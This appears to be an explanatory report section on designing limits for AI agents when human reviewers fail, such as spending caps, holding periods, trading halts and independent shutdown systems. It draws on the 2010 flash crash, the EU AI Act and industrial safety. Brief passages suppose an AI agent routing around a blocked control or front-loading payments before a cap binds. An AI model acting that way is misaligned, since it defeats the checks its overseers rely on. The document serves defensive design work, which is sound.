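Collecting 300 results is slow, however, because planted errors have to stay rare. The two clerks do 1,800 reviews a month, so if one payment in a hundred is wrong, they see 18 real errors. If the manager planted another 18 a month, she would need almost a year and a half to collect 300 results. An organisation with 50 reviewers could collect them in a few weeks.

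A ceiling can also do harm. Even if a tired clerk stops only 61% of wrong payments, the company loses more when the payments beyond her 30th go out unreviewed than when she keeps going. The ceiling helps only if those payments wait until the next day or go to a fresh colleague, or if rest makes her noticeably better at reviewing afterwards.

Mitchell and colleagues also propose that reviewers who miss planted errors should get a break, a different task or retraining. They admit that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the results to judge performance instead. Clerks who feared for their jobs might learn to spot planted errors without getting better at finding real ones.

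### What European law will require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and critical infrastructure. According to the unofficial copy in INNOQ's *Article 14*, companies must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, a system must, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, enable its overseers to understand its capacities and limitations, monitor it for anomalies, interpret its output and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to override the output or intervene.

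These duties cover much of what Sterz and colleagues call causal power and epistemic access. But they concern what the system allows overseers to do, and Article 14 doesn't set the share of errors that overseers must catch. A company could comply by giving its staff a working override and a warning about automation bias, even if the staff then approved nearly everything. The strictest rule applies to systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. With some exceptions for policing, migration and border control, nobody may act on such an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it.

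The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July the EU postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, citing delays in preparing technical standards and national supervision, among other reasons. The new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The Luxembourg business federation FEDIL lists human oversight among the postponed obligations. Most coding agents, and AIs that pay a company's own suppliers, probably won't count as high-risk, so Article 14 may never apply to many of the agents that act directly.

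Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, doubts that these policies work. He examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world and found two flaws. First, most research suggests that people can't reliably do what the policies ask of them. Second, the policies therefore create a false sense of security. A government can adopt a faulty algorithm, point to the human who oversees it, and leave that person with the blame when it fails, as in Elish's moral crumple zone.

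Green wrote before the EU adopted the AI Act, and the final text does mention automation bias, but telling people about a bias doesn't necessarily free them from it. His reading of the evidence may also be somewhat too bleak, since Sterz and colleagues call the research mixed and cite cases in which operators caught an automated system's errors.

He proposes that governments keep both human oversight and algorithms, but that an agency, before using an algorithm, justify in writing why it suits the decision, include evidence that the planned oversight works, and then obtain public review and approval. A private company has no equivalent of public approval, but it could still require the written justification. If a test with planted errors showed that its clerks stopped only one wrong payment in seven, the manager could not cite the clerks as a safeguard and would need other reasons for letting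 the AI prepare those payments.

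## Limits that work when no person responds in time

A manager who can't rely on her clerks to catch wrong payments can still limit the loss by reducing the AI's reach, the harm per hour or the response time beforehand. In the earlier example, a fault caused 200 wrong payments an hour, each of 5,000 euros, and cost the company 4 million euros over 4 hours.

Narrow permissions and separate accounts limit what an AI can affect. The manager could give the AI its own account and put 900,000 euros into it each morning, enough for a usual day's 180 payments. The fault would empty the account in 54 minutes, but the loss would stop at 900,000 euros. This limit fails if the bank automatically tops up the account from the main one. Permissions can also rule out a kind of harm. For example, an AI that can't edit the supplier database can't replace a supplier's account number, however long it runs.

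A rate limit or spending cap reduces the harm per hour. With a cap of 250,000 euros an hour, the fault costs 1 million euros in 4 hours instead of 4 million. The office normally pays out 150,000 euros an hour, so on most days nobody would notice the cap. At every payment, the bank has to count what the AI has spent in the previous 60 minutes. If the allowance reset on the hour instead, an AI that can send a payment every second could spend 250,000 euros just before eleven o'clock and another 250,000 just after. The cap also has to block payments, unlike the limit on Knight Capital's account, which blocked no trades.

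### Holding, staging and undoing

A holding period delays the effect so that people can act first. If every payment waits 24 hours and the company finds the fault after 4, it can cancel all 800 wrong payments and lose nothing. If finding and stopping the fault takes longer than the hold, the loss is

harm per hour × (response time − 24 hours)

With a response time of 30 hours, that comes to 6 million euros, or 1.5 million if the hourly cap also applies. Cancellation also has to work. If it fails for one payment in twenty, 40 of the 800 still go out and cost 200,000 euros. A hold is useless when the first warning comes from the effect of the payments. If that warning is a supplier's complaint that her money hasn't arrived, holding the payments for a day delays her complaint by a day too.

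Staged release applies a change to a small part of the work first. If a new version of the AI causes the fault but handles only one payment in twenty on its first day, while the old version handles the rest, the company loses 200,000 euros in 4 hours. Staging does not protect against a fault that was already in the old version.

Backups and cancellable transactions make harm recoverable. If the bank can get back 90% of the money, the final loss is 400,000 euros. Backups need to be stored where the AI can't change them, and the company has to keep them for longer than damage might go unnoticed. If it keeps 30 days of copies and nobody notices for 40 days that the AI has been corrupting supplier records, every copy contains some of the damage.

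An automatic halt shortens the response time. A program could stop all payments once 40 have gone to recently changed bank accounts. If all the wrong payments went to such accounts, the program would act after 12 minutes. Unlike the cap, the halt works only if somebody has correctly guessed what a fault will look like.

| Design | Quantity it limits | Loss from the 4-hour fault, in euros |
|---|---|---|
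| None | | 4,000,000 |
| Cap of 250,000 an hour | Harm per hour | 1,000,000 |
| Separate account holding 900,000 | Reach | 900,000 |
| Recovery of 90% of the money | Harm that lasts | 400,000 |
| Halt after 40 suspicious payments | Response time | 200,000 |
| 24-hour hold | Harm that takes effect before people act | 0, if every cancellation works |

### Ten agents and one total

Suppose the company now runs ten payment agents and gives each its own cap of 250,000 euros an hour. If they share a fault, together they can send out up to 2.5 million euros an hour. In 4 hours the company could lose 10 million, more than the single agent lost with no cap.

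The cap therefore has to cover the total. Before it pays, each agent could reserve money from a shared allowance in a single step that checks the balance and deducts the amount. If these were separate steps, two agents could both find 5,000 euros left and both spend it. One faulty agent can still use up the shared allowance and leave the other nine waiting, so the manager could add a smaller cap on each agent, say 50,000 euros, within the total of 250,000.

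When the agents belong to different companies, there may be nobody who can cap the total. If ten firms' agents accept the same forged invoice, each firm's cap limits its own loss, but the forger still collects ten payments. Reid and colleagues warn of failures between organisations' agents that no single organisation's controls can address. They suggest shared frameworks and public infrastructure for such cases.

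### The crash of 6 May 2010

US stock markets had this problem with separate limits on the afternoon of 6 May 2010. The main share indices were already down more than 4% when they fell another 5–6% within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly, according to the SEC's *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*. A large seller had been using a program to sell E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 index of large American companies.

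The program had a kind of rate limit. It set its selling pace by the trading volume of the previous minute, without regard to price or time, according to the official report as quoted by Mother Jones (2010). But fast trading firms then began passing the same contracts back and forth, which raised the volume and so presumably the amount the program could sell. A fixed limit on contracts per minute wouldn't have risen with the volume.

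At 2:45:28 p.m. the futures exchange CME automatically paused E-mini trading. Its chairman explained the mechanism to a Senate subcommittee two weeks later (Duffy, 2010, *Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy*). Some traders place "stop orders", which sell automatically once the price falls to a chosen level, and each sale can push the price low enough to set off the next. One order for 150 contracts lowered the price from 1,062 to 1,060.25. That set off others, which lowered it to 1,059. Another 150 contracts then lowered it to 1,056, where there were more orders.

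CME's rule stops such a chain when it would move the price by more than 6 points, about half a percent. The exchange matched no orders for five seconds, but traders could still enter orders at a stated price and change or cancel existing ones. Trading resumed at 1,056.75, and the price reached 1,097 within three minutes.

Duffy had an interest in crediting his exchange's rule, and the timing doesn't prove that the pause caused the recovery. Still, no supervisor could have understood the situation and stopped trading that quickly. The pause also didn't stop the selling program, which kept selling until 2:51, when the market was already rising, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

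Individual shares had less protection. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in the consulting firm Accenture at 2:46:10, but other exchanges had no matching rule, and Duffy believes orders moved there. Within two minutes, Accenture shares had traded for one cent. A separate rule could halt trading on all the exchanges, but it required a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index, which fell about 9%. The MWCB Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), a study by the exchanges, explains that the 10% rule didn't apply after 2:30 p.m. anyway.

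### The halts adopted afterwards

In June 2010 the SEC approved a rule under which every US exchange would stop trading a share for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). The exchanges later replaced this rule with "limit up/limit down" price bands, and trades may not take place outside a share's band. For a large company's share that has averaged 25 dollars over the previous five minutes, the band runs from 23.75 to 26.25 dollars, or 5% either way. For most other shares above 3 dollars, it is 10% either way. If the best price on offer reaches the edge of the band and stays there for 15 seconds, trading in the share pauses for five minutes.

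Prices reached the edge in this way 97,195 times in 2025, and 10,763 pauses followed, according to the LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026). So the short restriction was enough about eight times in nine. A payments office could copy this by holding an unusual batch for a few minutes and halting everything only if the pattern continued.

The exchanges also revised the market-wide trading halt, which now depends on how far the S&P 500 falls from the previous day's close. A 7% fall stops trading for 15 minutes, a 13% fall stops it for another 15, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. The 15-minute halts apply until 3:25 p.m.

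The 7% halt took effect four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, including once on 16 March, one second after the market opened. Each time, trading in more than 9,000 shares stopped promptly. CME's staff, by contrast, halted the related futures by hand when they heard the announcement on a conference call. Conditions for a human response were nearly ideal, because the call was already open before each halt, but the response still took about a minute. About 4,400 contracts were traded in the meantime. At one payment a second, a minute's delay would cost the payments office 300,000 euros.

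It is harder to say whether the halts calmed the market. The MWCB Working Group found that price swings subsided after trading resumed and concluded that the halts had worked. The World Federation of Exchanges also found that conditions improved. Both groups represent exchanges, which run the halts. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* compared the changes with those in a control group and found that volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices increased immediately after reopening. But trading volume also rose, especially purchases of the hardest-hit shares, and the study concludes that the halts helped stabilise the market. The sample is only four halts in ten days, and the Federal Reserve cut interest rates to nearly zero during that period.

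A halt might also speed up the fall it is meant to stop, if people rush to sell before it starts. Chen, who helped study E-mini trades from 2013 to 2020, told MIT Sloan that some investors do sell aggressively to get ahead of a halt. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy noted that prices in March 2020 seemed to fall faster as they neared the threshold, but the World Federation of Exchanges found that traders held back. BloombergQuint's *Do 'Circuit Breakers' Calm Markets or Panic Them?* describes a set of halts introduced in 2016 and suspended after four days because critics blamed them for panic selling.

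The Working Group rejects this "magnet effect" at 7% partly because prices fell further after trading resumed. That is weak evidence, since it doesn't show why people sold before the halt. A similar effect could occur with AI agents. If an agent has to finish a task by Friday and can see its allowance running out, it might make its largest payments earlier.

### A separate shutdown system for the tank

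Engineers in industrial plants commonly separate the system that runs a process from the one that shuts it down. Suppose an AI controls the flow into the tank from the earlier example, whose inlet pipe can carry at most 800 cubic metres an hour. A safety system would have its own level sensor near the top of the tank, simple controller and valve on the inlet pipe, none of them connected to the AI.

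When only 50 cubic metres of space remain, the sensor signals the controller, which cuts the power to the valve, and a spring closes it. The valve needs power to stay open, so a broken cable or a failed controller also closes it. If closing takes a minute, at most about 13 cubic metres more can enter, and the tank doesn't overflow. The sensor responds to the actual surface of the liquid, so it still works if the AI's model of the tank has left out the sediment. A person has to reset the valve by hand before the tank can fill again.

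One sensor can fail, so plants often install three and close the valve when any two detect a high level. If each sensor misses a high level one time in 100, and they fail independently, the chance that at least two miss it is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

or about one in 3,400. The same arrangement reduces false alarms, since one faulty sensor can't stop the plant alone. But the calculation is far too optimistic if the same sludge can coat all three.

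The valve is another weak point, because it may stay open for years and then stick when it has to close. If it sticks once in 20 years on average and engineers test it once a year, a stuck valve goes unnoticed for about six months, so the protection is missing about 2.5% of the time. Testing every three months reduces this to about 0.6%.

Such systems do fail, as they did at the Buncefield fuel depot in England in December 2005. A tank's gauge stuck while petrol was flowing in, and the independent high-level switch didn't work either, because nobody had fitted the padlock needed to hold its test lever in place. The tank overflowed, and the vapour exploded.

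A physical interlock prevents a machine from entering a dangerous state. Some plants use one key for two valves. Each valve needs the key to open and releases it only when locked shut, so nobody can open both at once. A motor that opened a valve without the key would defeat this. A narrower inlet pipe is simpler, and no command can make it carry more than its size allows. But interlocks protect only against the dangers their designers thought of, so an AI could still fill a tank with the wrong chemical if nobody had planned for that.

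### When nobody answers

A system that asks people for a decision also needs a rule for what happens if they don't reply. For example, an approval gate blocks a payment until somebody approves it, while a 24-hour hold lets the payment go out after 24 hours unless somebody cancels it.

The better default depends on whether waiting costs more than the errors a check would prevent. Suppose each day of delay costs 10 euros and a clerk's check would catch nine in ten wrong payments. If one in 100 payments of 5,000 euros is wrong, skipping the check costs 45 euros per payment on average, so the payment should wait a day for the clerk. If only one in 1,000 is wrong, skipping the check costs 4.50 euros, so the payment should go out. A payment of 20 million euros should wait at either error rate.

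Stopping a process partway can be dangerous. A chemical reactor that produces its own heat may overheat if a shutdown also stops the cooling pump. Closing a tank's inlet while the upstream pump keeps running can damage the pipe. A software agent that stops after deleting old customer records but before writing the new ones leaves the company with neither.

Stopping one part of a system can also disturb another. On 24 August 2015, nearly half of the shares held by exchange-traded funds didn't start trading when the New York Stock Exchange opened, partly because of safeguards against a crash, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. These funds trade like shares, and their prices normally follow those of the shares they hold. Without those prices to go by, the funds fell rapidly and set off halts of their own. The Trade's *Market opening failures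 increased summer volatility* puts the total at 1,278 halts. *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* (Gerig and Murphy, 2016) found that trading paused in 302 of 1,569 funds. The late openings can't explain everything, since a fund of Nasdaq-listed shares also swung sharply.

Where neither stopping nor continuing is safe, designers choose a **safe state** and have the system move to it. The reactor closes its feed and keeps the cooling on. The database agent restores the old records before it stops. The payments office could keep paying wages and tax from a list fixed in advance and hold everything else. Someone has to choose the safe state before the emergency, and the right choice can change with circumstances. Holding all supplier payments may be harmless on the 10th of the month but cause a power cut on the 30th.

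### What has been tried with AI agents

Automatic blocking has the most direct evidence, which comes from tests of Anthropic's automated reviewer. Many teams use narrow permissions and isolated test environments, but these can fail, as the Hugging Face intrusion showed. The failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined suggest that recovery often takes more than restoring an agent's own state.

Spending caps, holding periods, trading halts and independent shutdown systems come from banking, stock markets and industry. No published experiment appears to measure how much they reduce harm from AI agents. SiliconANGLE's *Why ‘human in the loop’ falls short* (2026), an opinion piece by the industry analyst Jason Bloomberg, lists fixed permissions, rate limits and compulsory delays among common proposals for agents, but offers no measurements.

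Some of the evidence borrowed from other fields should carry over well to AI. A bank that refuses every payment above a cap blocks an oversized payment whether a clerk, a faulty script or an AI submitted it. The evidence carries over less well when a design assumes that whatever it restrains won't look for a way around it. A shutoff valve, for example, only has to stop a liquid, whereas an AI agent that finds one route blocked may try another. A test of a spending cap should therefore give the agent a reason to exceed the cap and access to every other route it would have in real use.

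### Permitted actions that do harm

An hourly cap still permits large losses over time. Under a cap of 250,000 euros an hour, an AI running day and night could lose 180 million euros in 30 days. Daily and monthly caps limit the total, but only for kinds of harm that the company measures. A spending cap would not stop an agent that gives away one customer's address in each of 10,000 emails.

The result can be harmful even when each action is within the rules and each component works as designed. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) therefore applies a safety engineering method that starts from the losses people want to prevent and the states that could lead to them. In the payments office, people using this method might start with "money reaches somebody the company doesn't owe" and then look for every combination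 of permitted steps that leads to that loss. This is more work than setting a cap, and it still depends on people thinking of the right losses.

Actions that seem reversible can do lasting harm in the same way. An agent that publishes a confidential page can take it down five minutes later, but it can't delete the copies people have made. Duffy told the Senate that after the 2010 crash people were confused about which trades the exchanges would cancel. Someone who had bought a share cheaply and then sold it could have the purchase cancelled and still owe the share to the buyer. An action is safely reversible only if nobody outside has seen it or relied on it yet, which is a good reason to hold it before release instead of planning to undo it later.

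### Limits that get in the way

Limits also delay useful work. If the office has to pay 3 million euros on the last day of a quarter, the payments take 12 hours under the hourly cap. Delay can be worse when the work is meant to stop harm. If an intruder is copying 100 records a second from each of 30 servers, and a rate limit lets the security program disconnect only one server a minute, the last server stays connected for about half an hour and the intruder copies about 180,000 records from it.

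The company can set looser limits on protective actions than on the opposite actions. The program could disconnect servers immediately but need approval to reconnect them, and the payments AI could cancel payments faster than it sends them. This works only if the protective action is fairly harmless. A program that can disconnect every server in a hospital at once also needs a limit on disconnecting them.

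People may also remove limits that get in their way. Bloomberg argues that when a business wants its agents to be faster and more powerful, "the business will win and governance will suffer". Claude Code users' readiness to switch off permission checks partly supports his claim. The company can make removal harder by keeping the cap in the bank's software, requiring two people to raise it and making every exception expire after a day. It can also choose limits that seldom interfere with ordinary work, so fewer people want to remove them.

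Such limits need revision. When the US exchanges introduced market-wide halts in 1988, the first threshold was a fall of 250 points in the Dow, then about 12%. As share prices rose, 250 points became a smaller percentage. The exchanges raised the threshold to 350 points in 1997, but that October trading stopped after a fall of only 4.54%, which most people in the industry thought was far too small. The exchanges changed the threshold to 10% in 1998 and to 7% after the 2010 crash.

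A cap fixed in euros would likewise become too tight as the company grew. A cap set as a share of current spending would become too loose, because wrong payments would raise both spending and the cap, much as heavier trading let the selling program sell faster in 2010. The market-wide halt avoids both problems by measuring from the previous day's close, which today's trading can't change. The manager could similarly base each month's cap on payments an auditor has already checked.
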